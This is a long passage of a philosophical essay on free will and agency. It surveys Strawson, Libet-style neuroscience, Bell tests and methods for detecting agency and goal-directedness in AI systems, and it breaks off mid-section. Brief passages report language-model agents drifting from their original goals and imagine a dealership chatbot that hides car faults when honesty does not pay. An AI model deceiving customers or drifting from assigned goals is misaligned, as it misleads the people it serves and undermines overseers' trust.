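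Strawson thought that our reactive attitudes as a whole neither have nor need an external justification. He may be right that we could never give them up, but that is not evidence that anyone is responsible, just as our inability to stop believing in free will is not evidence that we have it. An incompatibilist can also criticise these attitudes by their own standards. She will say that we already excuse people who could not have done anything else, and that if determinism is true, nobody ever could. Strawson's defenders answer that we excuse people because of ignorance, force or incapacity, and that determinism implies none of these.

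The evidence that could show the whole practice is mistaken therefore depends on what the practice assumes. If resentment assumes only that people can understand and respond to reasons, psychologists could undermine it by finding that reasons never affect what anyone does and that people invent them afterwards. If it assumes transcendental freedom, no finding could show that it is mistaken or correct.

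### What people go by when they ascribe free will to robots

Several experiments have examined how people decide whether a robot has free will. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, Shepherd (2014) asked 179 adults to read about future humanoid machines. These machines look, talk and act so much like people that only something like an X-ray could reveal the difference. Some participants read that the machines feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. Others read that the machines do none of these things. In the story, a machine called Sal notices that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either returns it or steals it.

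Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that Sal had acted of his own free will, on a scale from 1 to 6. The average was 4.98 for the conscious Sal and 2.97 for the nonconscious one, and whether he had returned or stolen the wallet made no difference. Judgements about moral responsibility, control and blame followed the same pattern. Of the 94 participants who read about the nonconscious Sal, 68 agreed to some extent that such a machine made sense.

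In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall tried to find out why consciousness matters to people when they judge whether something has free will. In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or humanoid robots doing ordinary things, such as freeing a dog's paw from a grate or choosing between two breakfast cereals. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others that programmers had given them everything they needed to know. The students ascribed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, although both behaved identically. Whether the robots could learn made no detectable difference. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences ascribed more free will to them, but this doesn't show which judgement led to the other.

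In the second study, the researchers told 278 students whether the robots were conscious. Students ascribed more free will to the robots described as conscious, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and they did not hold them any more responsible. The description made almost no further difference to how much free will students ascribed once the researchers accounted for how far each student thought the robots could feel emotions, including guilt, pride and regret. Whether students thought the robots could experience sounds or smells had no significant effect. Nahmias and colleagues conclude that people may regard a being as free only if its choices matter to it, and they connect this with Strawson's reactive attitudes.

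The evidence for that explanation is weak. The students rated the robots' emotions and free will in the same questionnaire, so some may have first decided that the robots were free and then credited them with guilt and pride. The two experiments also described consciousness differently. Shepherd's nonconscious machines did not consciously deliberate, while the description in the second student study mentioned only pain, colours and emotions. This may partly explain why Shepherd found a much larger effect.

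It would also fit the proposal by Sytsma and Snater (2021), in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, that most people use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control, rather than having felt experiences. If so, someone who reads that a robot is not conscious may conclude that it isn't in control of what it does, and deny it free will for that reason. The experiments would then show much less about the importance of feelings than they seem to.

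People's judgements don't settle whether a robot is free. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* relies partly on these experiments to argue that no current AI system has free will in a strong sense, or moral responsibility, because none can feel emotions such as guilt. But the experiments show at most what people require before they call something free. They don't show whether a given system meets that requirement, or whether people are right to require it. The second student study is also weak support for the claim about responsibility, since describing the robots as conscious had no effect on judgements of responsibility. People also apply their requirements very differently. Astobiza (2023) notes that some perceive minds in companies, while others are reluctant to attribute minds to animals or even to other people.

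Shepherd's two versions of Sal behaved identically, and participants could distinguish them only because they had read in the story which one was conscious. The buyer, by contrast, has to infer whether the dealer and the chatbot are conscious from their behaviour and from whatever he knows about how each works.

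## What experiments on human decisions measure

We could study how the dealer decides by recording her brain activity as she does it. Neuroscientists have done this with people making much simpler choices, such as when to flick a wrist, and some have concluded that free will is an illusion. Their experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a person's conscious intention causes her movement, that an observer can predict her choice, and that earlier events determine it.

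### Libet and the readiness potential

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that a slow change in voltage on the scalp, which they called the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before people make a movement at a time they choose. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people are already aware of intending to move when the readiness potential begins. Libet (1999) later explained that, on the traditional view of free will, the conscious intention should appear before the readiness potential or at its onset, and command the brain to act.

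Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tested six students and could use the data from five. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, the student flexed the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The researchers could not measure the readiness potential reliably for a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from 40 movements.

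When the students said they had not planned any of the 40 movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, so the gap between the readiness potential and the urge was about 350 milliseconds. When the students had planned some of the movements, the gap was about 800 milliseconds.

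Libet's timings show at most that the conscious intention did not start the process that led to the movement. Haggard and Libet argue that if the intention follows the start of the readiness potential, "conscious free will cannot exist", because the intention must then be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause. But an intention can result from earlier brain activity and still cause the movement, just as a buyer's question can cause a dealer to decide and her decision can cause her answer. To learn whether the intention contributed, an experimenter would have to find out whether the hand would have moved without it.

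Libet and colleagues were more cautious in 1983. They thought a person might still consciously veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it began, and some students reported urges they had stopped. They also said that their results did not rule out conscious control of actions that people deliberate about first.

### Predicting a choice

Libet's students chose only when to move. In 2008 Soon, Brass and colleagues, in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, also let people choose which of two buttons to press. The researchers screened 36 people for those who pressed left and right about equally often without being told to, scanned 14 of them and analysed the data from 12. The scanner tracked brain activity through changes in blood oxygen while each person watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Participants pressed either button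 when they felt the urge, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided.

The researchers trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with each choice. In two regions, one at the front of the brain and one towards the back, these patterns contained information about the choice seven seconds before the person reported making it. Blood flow lags behind brain activity, so the true figure may be as much as ten seconds. But the predictions from these regions were right at most about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

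The experiment therefore shows that some choices are slightly predictable, but not that anything determines them. Even nearly perfect predictions would not show that the choices are determined. A physicist can be almost certain that at least one atom in a large radioactive sample will decay in the next second, even if nothing determines when each atom decays.

It is also unclear whether the early pattern was a decision or a slight leaning towards one button, which the person could still go against. In a press release from the science news service idw, the team warned they did not yet know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person can reverse a decision that these regions have prepared.

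Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded individual neurons in 12 patients with epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The patients pressed a key while watching a clock like Libet's. The electrodes picked up 1,019 "units", each either a single neuron or a small group. In the middle of the frontal lobe, 17 per cent of the units changed their firing rate before the patient reported an urge to press, compared with 8 per cent in the temporal lobe. A program using 256 units from an area that helps to prepare movements could predict the urge with more than 80 per cent accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it.

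That figure is not comparable with the 60 per cent in the scanner study. The program was distinguishing the activity just before an urge from the activity a second or two earlier, not predicting which of two things a patient would do. It also combined units from different patients as though they belonged to one brain. With 37 units recorded together in a single session, its accuracy was 73 per cent half a second before the urge. Fried and colleagues say it is unclear whether the changes in firing cause the urge.

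### Whether the early signal is a decision

All of these experimenters looked at brain activity that ended in a movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argue that selecting activity in this way can make random fluctuations look like preparation. Suppose a river's level fluctuates randomly, and the river floods whenever it rises above its banks. Because the level changes little from one day to the next, the river is usually high for some days before a flood. Someone who averages the records leading up to every flood will see a gradual rise and may think that each flood began when the rise did. But the average leaves out the many times the river reached similar levels and fell again without flooding.

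In their model, the brain activity *x* that leads to a movement changes in small steps:

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away, *ξ* is a new random number at each step, and *c* sets the size of the random part. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Without the random part, *x* would settle at *I*/*k*. Schurger and his co-authors suggest that someone who has agreed to move at some unspecified time keeps *I*/*k* a little below the threshold, and a chance fluctuation then carries *x* up to it.

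They had 16 people perform Libet's task and set the model's values to match how long people waited before moving. The same values then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in the 14 people who showed one. In a second experiment, people pressed a button as soon as they heard a click, and the clicks came at random times. If activity is always wandering, some clicks will come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those. Before the clicks that got the fastest third of responses, the voltage had already shifted further in the direction of the readiness potential than before those that got the slowest third, although nobody could have known when a click would come.

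Libet had considered a similar idea in 1983. He replied that something would still have to start the drift towards the threshold when the average begins to rise, so the brain would still begin the action unconsciously. But the averaged record has a starting point even if nothing special happened then before any particular movement, as with the river and its floods. In the model, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds beforehand, which is also when people say they feel the urge. Schurger and colleagues admit that they have shown only that the readiness potential *could* be spontaneous activity.

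If they are right, Libet did not find a decision that the brain had made before the person knew about it. But the randomness in the model doesn't support the idea of an undetermined will, because the term *ξ* stands for whatever the model leaves out, and an ordinary deterministic computer program can generate it.

### Choices that matter

In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with choices that people had reasons to care about. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In some trials, the charity a person picked would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever one the person picked. People took about 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1.0 second over the others. Their choices agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91 per cent of the time when the choice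 mattered and 52 per cent when it didn't.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no significant one before the deliberate choices. To test whether it was absent, they calculated Bayes factors, which here are the likelihood of the data if there is a signal divided by their likelihood if there is none. In the main analysis the factors were 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones, which is weak evidence either way. When the researchers measured the voltage from a different starting point, the factor was 0.33, so the data were about three times as likely if there was no signal. But 5 of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. Maoz and colleagues call the signal absent "or at least strongly diminished", and the weaker description seems safer.

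This is a good reason not to apply Libet's result to the dealer, but it does not show that conscious thought starts deliberate choices. People pressed a key once they had decided, and nobody timed when they became aware of deciding. In the researchers' model, another part of the brain compares the values of the two charities until one of them reaches a threshold. That comparison might also begin before the person is aware of it.

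### When people say they decided

Libet, Soon and Fried all had to rely on people's reports of when they decided. Libet tested his students' accuracy by applying faint pulses to the hand at unpredictable times. On average, the students reported feeling the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early, and he could correct for this because he knew when each pulse had occurred. He had no such record of when an urge occurred, so he couldn't check those reports the same way. The students also reported being aware of moving about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active. When they had timed their movements earlier in the session, they reported their urges about 50 milliseconds sooner.

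These discrepancies are too small to account for a gap of 350 milliseconds, but they suggest that the reports depend partly on the procedure. *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness* found that changing the clock's settings changes when people say they intended to act. Fried and his co-authors estimated that errors of about 200 milliseconds would make little difference to their own results, but that errors of several hundred milliseconds would matter.

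*Decoding time from space*, a 2026 review of the clock method, relates Libet's interpretation to his theory that we become conscious of a touch about half a second after it happens, but experience it as happening when it did. If people misdate touches in this way, they may misdate urges too. The error could make the gap between the readiness potential and the urge larger or smaller.

No error of this kind could explain a lead of seven seconds. But the task assumes that a decision happens at a single moment, and someone might lean towards the left button for several seconds before she would call it a decision. Soon and his co-authors argue that participants did not consciously decide early, because the parts of the brain that control movement showed no sign of the choice until late. However, a person can lean towards a choice without preparing to move.

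Researchers also disagree about what makes an action voluntary. *Action fluency and conscious intention*, an experimental study from 2026, cites a proposal with four features: the person is conscious of the action, it is spontaneous or innovative, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Most neuroscientists have studied only one of these at a time. A flick of the wrist in Libet's laboratory is spontaneous, but the student has no reason to do it at one moment rather than another. The dealer's answer responds to reasons, but a question triggers it. Researchers could therefore learn a great deal about spontaneity from the wrist experiment while learning very little about the kind of choice for which people blame each other.

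### How a compatibilist and a Kantian read the results

Suppose neuroscientists could tell from the dealer's brain, ten seconds before she speaks, whether she will tell the truth. For a compatibilist, whether she was free depends on what the early brain activity was. If she was thinking about the buyer's safety, the prediction worked because her reasons settle what she says, and she was free. If the activity settled her answer before she had considered any reasons, and she made some up afterwards, she lacked the control that compatibilists care about. The 91 per cent agreement between people's choices and their ratings is some evidence that reasons do affect what people choose. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* (2008) adds that whether the scanner study threatens our freedom depends on whether "we" are only our conscious minds or our whole brains and bodies.

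Neither discovery would trouble a Kantian, since Kant accepted that a free person's conduct might be as calculable as an eclipse. A different result would not have helped the Kantian either. If Libet had found that the urge came a full second before the readiness potential, a Kantian would still expect the urge to have an earlier cause. Neither order would be more likely if the students had transcendental freedom than if they did not. The Kantian therefore has no reason to worry about Libet's results or to cite Schurger's or Maoz's as support.

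None of the experiments shows that choices are determined either, because no two trials had exactly the same past. Even if two trials were otherwise identical, the later one would have the earlier one in its past.

### Free choices in physics

Some physicists have used human choices in experiments without trying to find out whether people are free. A Bell test, named after the physicist John Bell, uses pairs of particles to test local realism, the view that things have their properties whether or not anyone observes them and that no influence travels faster than light. Two experimenters, Alice and Bob, stand some distance apart and each measure one particle from each pair. Each chooses between two settings on a measuring device and gets a result of +1 or −1.

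If local realism is true, we can suppose that each pair carries instructions that fix the result for every setting: *a*₀ or *a*₁ for Alice, and *b*₀ or *b*₁ for Bob. Then:

*a*₀*b*₀ + *a*₀*b*₁ + *a*₁*b*₀ − *a*₁*b*₁ = *a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁)

Bob's two values are either equal, which makes the second bracket zero, or opposite, which makes the first bracket zero. Either way the total is +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs, called *S*, must lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values of *S* up to about 2.83.

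Alice and Bob can each use only one setting per pair, so they have to estimate the four terms from different pairs. This works only if the mix of instructions the pairs carry is the same for every combination of settings. In symbols, P(*λ* | *x*, *y*) = P(*λ*), where *λ* is whatever the pairs carry and *x* and *y* are the settings. If the instructions could match the settings in advance, the two results might agree for the first three combinations and disagree for the fourth, which would make *S* equal 4 without violating local realism. A drug trial depends on a similar assumption, because its results will be misleading if healthier patients are more likely to get the drug.

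Physicists usually let devices choose the settings in a Bell test, but the devices are subject to the same physics being tested. Bell suggested using human choices. Abellán, Acín and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging local realism with human choices*, recruited about 100,000 people to play an online game in which they typed zeros and ones as unpredictably as they could. Twelve laboratories used the resulting 97,347,490 digits to choose the settings in 13 experiments, most of them on 30 November 2016. Most of the experiments strongly contradicted local realism. In Vienna, *S* was 2.639 with human choices and 2.643 with machine choices.

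The players' choices were not very random. The players typed 0 about 52 per cent of the time and switched between 0 and 1 about 64 per cent of the time, whereas a fair coin would give 50 per cent for both. These patterns did not spoil the test, because they matter only if the choices are related to what the particles carry.

Abellán and colleagues say that human free choice closes the loophole left by devices, but the experiment takes this freedom for granted. They explain that "free" here has a mathematical meaning, and that nobody can rule out a shared cause in the past of both the choices and the particles. The results support the claim that if human choices are free in this sense, and nothing travels faster than light, then some physical events are impossible to predict. The deterministic de Broglie–Bohm theory agrees with the results because it drops the second condition and allows distant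 particles to influence each other instantly. *Analysis of assumptions in BIG Bell Test experiments* (2019) points out that people choose too slowly for the tests to strictly exclude ordinary signals between the two sides, which at the speed of light could cross the Earth in 43 milliseconds.

A Bell test needs settings that are independent of the particles, which is much less than free will. A deterministic number generator can supply them, and so can a person whose upbringing determined every key she pressed, provided that whatever determined the output had nothing to do with the particles. Free will does not guarantee this independence either. If someone told Alice what each particle carried, she could freely choose her settings to match and ruin the test. Her choices would then depend on the particles as an honest car dealer's answer depends on the state of the gearbox, and nobody would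 think the dealer less free because of that.

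## Tests of whether a system is an agent

We cannot assume that the rival dealership's chatbot is an agent, as neuroscientists could assume of the people in their scanners. A system without goals cannot tell the truth for a good reason or a bad one. So before asking whether the chatbot is free, we have to find out whether it acts for goals, based on what it believes about the world, or only produces sentences that make it look as if it does.

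### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) started from how people predict things. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Chess players take the intentional stance when they expect a chess program to defend its queen, since they could not practically predict its moves by calculating the currents in its chips.

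The intentional stance is not always worth taking. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabola along which a stone falls, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is on the "knife edge", because describing it as a mechanism that starts the heating when the room is colder than the setting is not much simpler or more complicated than describing it as an agent that wants the room to be near the setting. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is a clearer case for the intentional stance. Part of it can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but it takes only a few words to say that it wants to win.

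Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system, his term for something with beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats successful prediction and explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, but not as what makes it one. Similarly, the success of theories that include gravity is evidence that gravity exists, but doesn't make it exist.

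Puppets are a problem for Dennett's definition. An audience can predict a puppet's behavior throughout a show by ascribing goals to it, and if that were enough for agency, the puppet would be an agent. List can say that the audience has good evidence of an agent but is wrong about where it is. Dennett could answer that the predictions would fail as soon as the puppeteer let go of the strings. That is true, but it relies on how the puppet would behave in other circumstances, not on the predictions the audience got right.

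Saunders's scientist in the supermarket is also a problem for Dennett's account. The scientist can predict every shopper from physics alone, so the intentional stance is of no use to him, but the shoppers are still agents. Dennett considered a similar case, in which Martians predict human beings as purely physical systems, and argued that the Martians would miss real patterns in our behaviour. This brings Dennett close to List. In practice they would collect the same evidence about the chatbot, and would disagree only about whether a system that passed every test might still not be an agent.

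List argues that the chatbot could be an agent even though it is an algorithm. He compares it to a human being, who is, at one level, only a collection of cells, none of which has a mind. A correct description of the cells does not make it wrong to say that the person went to work because she wanted to be paid. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no mechanism could be an agent, but it gives no reason to think that any particular mechanism is one.

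### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the physical and intentional stances into two hypotheses that an observer can compare. If the system is a device, it follows some fixed rule that links what it has just received and done to what it does next, perhaps with occasional slips. If it is an agent, it has one of a list of possible goals and usually makes a move that serves that goal best. As with the dealer's two possible motives, the observer starts by considering them equally likely and then applies Bayes' rule:

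P(agent | moves) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

Here *G* is the probability of the observed moves if the system is an agent, and *D* is their probability if it is a device.

Suppose an observer sees a cleaning robot make five moves, each in one of four possible directions. If the robot is an agent heading for its charger, each of these moves had a probability of 0.8, so the probability of all five, *G*, is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If it is a device that moves at random, each had a probability of 0.25, so the probability of all five, *D*, is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001. The odds that the robot is an agent are (0.8 / 0.25)⁵, or about 336 to 1.

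But random movement is a weak alternative hypothesis. Perhaps the charger is at the end of a winding passage, and a device that goes straight until it meets a wall, then turns right, would also have made each move with probability 0.8. If the observer compares the agent with this device, the odds return to 1 to 1, and the five moves are no evidence either way. If the device's rule gives each move a probability of 0.9, the odds are about 9 to 5 that the robot is such a device.

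One could always invent a rule afterwards that fits the five moves perfectly. Orseau and colleagues guard against this by averaging over all the rules a device might follow, weighting each by its initial probability. In their experiments, a device could respond to six kinds of square in front of it and to its own last move, which makes 24 situations. With four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. A rule chosen with hindsight has only a tiny share of the probability, so the wall-following rule cancels the evidence that the robot is an agent only if it was already fairly probable before the robot moved.

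One test used a triangle moving around a small grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. The method also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. When it ran in circles or followed the walls, the method classified it as a device. The test did not include staying near the walls as a possible goal, so it could not identify a wall-follower as an agent with that goal.

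In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. When the researchers considered only agents that never change goals, the odds were about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. After they added agents that sometimes switch goals, the same moves gave odds of about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. Odds this large can therefore reflect the weakness of the rival hypothesis more than the nature of the system.

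### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water. The method also doesn't help much with a system that makes a single choice between two options, since a rule for that choice is already as short as any description of a goal. They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy, its way of choosing what to do, if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

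Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. The mouse's chances of finding the cheese are:

- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7
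- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3

When cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will go right, but so will a clockwork mouse that always turns right. To tell them apart, the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and runs enough trials for the mouse to learn this. The mouse that wants cheese starts going left, while the clockwork mouse still goes right.

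Further interventions can reveal what the mouse wants for its own sake. Suppose the experimenter changes the ice so that a mouse that sets off to the right usually ends up on the left. A mouse that wants cheese will adapt to this too. But if it gets cheese equally often wherever it ends up, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, while a mouse that likes being on the right-hand square for its own sake will continue to adjust.

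On this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The puppet and its puppeteer are a similar case. Kenton and colleagues likewise say that when a program learns by trial and error, the training process is an agent, but the program it produces usually isn't, because it stops learning when training ends.

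A chatbot's training also ends before customers talk to it, but one can tell it, as one can tell a person, that its actions now have different effects. The rival dealership could inform its chatbot that customers who learn about faults have stopped buying, and see whether its answers change. The test works only if the system knows about the change, so if the answers stay the same, the chatbot might lack the goal of selling cars, or it might not have understood or believed what it read. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds all the agents in a situation and no others, but the proof assumes that agents always do what is best for their goals, which people and mice do not always do.

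### A necessary condition

Watching a system or changing its surroundings doesn't reveal its internal workings. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) argues that behaviour can mislead because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The paper sorts systems into three classes by how they turn inputs into outputs.

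A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. They put simple reflexes and ordinary thermostats here. A Class II system has a memory, so its response also depends on earlier inputs, but the rule that combines them never changes. Their example is the memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received before. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done:

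*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + *ε*ₜ

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

At time *t*, the system uses the rule *T*ₜ to turn the input *I*ₜ into the output *R*ₜ, with some random error *ε*ₜ. It then uses *G* to revise the rule based on that output. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are. In a simulation, they drove an ordinary memristor with a repeating voltage, and its current-voltage graph traced the same loop each time. When they added a mechanism that slowly adjusted the memristor's sensitivity, the loop drifted, which put the device in Class III, though few people would call it an agent.

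The line between Class II and Class III is probably less objective than Kagan and colleagues would like. Michie's matchbox machine is in Class III if the beads count as part of its rule for choosing moves, and in Class II if they count as part of its memory. The same choice arises for any system that fits the equations, because *G* never changes. This includes the chatbot, whose network stays the same during a conversation while each message affects how it answers the next. Their criterion therefore seems to depend on how the observer divides a system into rule and memory, even though they reject accounts on which agency depends on the observer's frame of reference.

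### How goal-directed language models are

Researchers have recently tried to measure how far language models, the systems behind chatbots, pursue the goals that people give them. It would be a mistake to measure this by success alone, because a system may fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

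goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two blocks from a set of three, four or five. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were unreliable, so it needed several. The researchers separately tested how accurately the model measured a block when that was its only task, then calculated how tall its towers would be if it measured as accurately while building. Suppose towers of randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, towers built with that accuracy would average 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

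Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Every model measured each block fewer times when it also had to build something. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not eliminate the shortfall. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to be brief, so a low score may reflect a second goal, brevity, rather than a lack of goals.

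A system's goals can also drift during long interactions. *Technical Report* (2025) describes a study in which language model agents were asked to state their goals after long series of interactions. The longer they had worked on a different, instrumental goal, the further their stated goals and actions had moved from the original one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal workings of a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on grids with walls. It made an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. But when the researchers removed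 the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

The researchers then trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid from activity inside the model. A model that makes a wrong turn because its map is wrong may still be pursuing its goal, like a driver with an old road atlas. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best according to the reconstructed map, as were 57.9 per cent of its mistakes on the real grid.

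The evidence that the model uses this map to choose its moves is suggestive but incomplete. Only four moves are possible, and often two are equally good, so some mistakes would fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed map. In preliminary experiments, the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity, but its choices changed only when they did so in all layers at once. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the internal map causes the behaviour.

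The experiment closest to Kenton's test gave a negative result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first asked seven language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. The choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes for each model and predict 94.4 per cent of its further choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, accident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won, and varied only that outcome. If the rankings reflected goals, the models should have written better when winning would fund an outcome they ranked highly.

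The models did not produce clearly better work when a higher-ranked outcome was at stake. A panel of other language models, which did not know about the outcomes, preferred the entry with the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. The models could have done better, because when the researchers urged them to try hard, the panel preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. Urging led to a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the higher-ranked outcomes made a clear difference in none.

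This is good evidence that the models do not work to bring about the outcomes they say they prefer, but weaker evidence that they have no goals at all. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, and a conscientious translator would work equally carefully whichever charity stood to benefit. When winning would fund something harmful, however, the panel preferred a model's entry to one it had written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time. The models may have been avoiding harm, or harmful topics may make their writing worse.

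### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals have no natural boundaries. A mouse running towards a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Another is that agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and calculating this becomes impractical as the number of possible moves grows.

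The first point is right about any single observation, but further experiments can narrow the goals down, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or feeding the mouse beforehand. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, as with most scientific hypotheses. The second point shows that the calculations are hard, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to calculate.

The result of a test depends on which hypotheses one compares, as the triangle that changed course showed. But once the hypotheses are chosen, the observer cannot also choose which of them predicts best. If a system passes these tests, a hypothesis about its goals predicts its behaviour better than the rival hypotheses tried so far, in the circumstances tested so far. When the rivals are strong and the circumstances varied, that is a good reason to call the system an agent.

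Passing the test is not yet a reason to call a system a moral agent. A stalking cat would also pass, because it changes its path when the bird moves. Suppose a dealership's chatbot admits to faults when honesty brings customers back and hides them when it doesn't. The chatbot adapts to the effects of its answers, as Kenton's definition requires, and does so more visibly than a dealer who tells the truth whatever it costs her. If an experimenter varied only the money, the honest dealer's behavior wouldn't change, so she would seem no more an agent than a clockwork mouse.

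To find out whether a dealer wants a buyer to know about the gearbox, the experimenter would have to change what it takes to inform him, for example by sending her a buyer who speaks only Portuguese. If she looked for an interpreter, that would be evidence that she wanted him to know. A chatbot that switched to Portuguese might have the same goal. But the test would not distinguish her from a dealer who informs her buyers only because she is afraid of a lawsuit, since that dealer would look for an interpreter too.

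## Tests of whether a system has free will

Even if a car dealership's chatbot passed every test for agency, we would not know whether it had the free will to lie about a gearbox, since a stalking cat is an agent too. Christian List thinks we could find out by asking how best to explain what the chatbot does, which is also how he decides whether something is an agent.

### List's three conditions

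According to List, a system has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it acts for goals, in the light of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it could take different courses of action.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He bases these conditions on how people ordinarily distinguish free actions from unfree ones. A judge treats a man who planned an assault differently from a man who hit someone while sleepwalking. She doesn't ask whether the planner could have broken the laws of nature, or whether he controlled everything that formed his character. Nobody could meet those requirements, so a concept of free will that included them would not help her tell the two men apart.

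List defines causal control with two counterfactuals, claims about what would happen if things were different. A mental state is the "difference-making cause" of an action if both of these are true:

1. Without that mental state, the person would not perform the action.
2. With that mental state, the person would also perform the action in other, similar circumstances.

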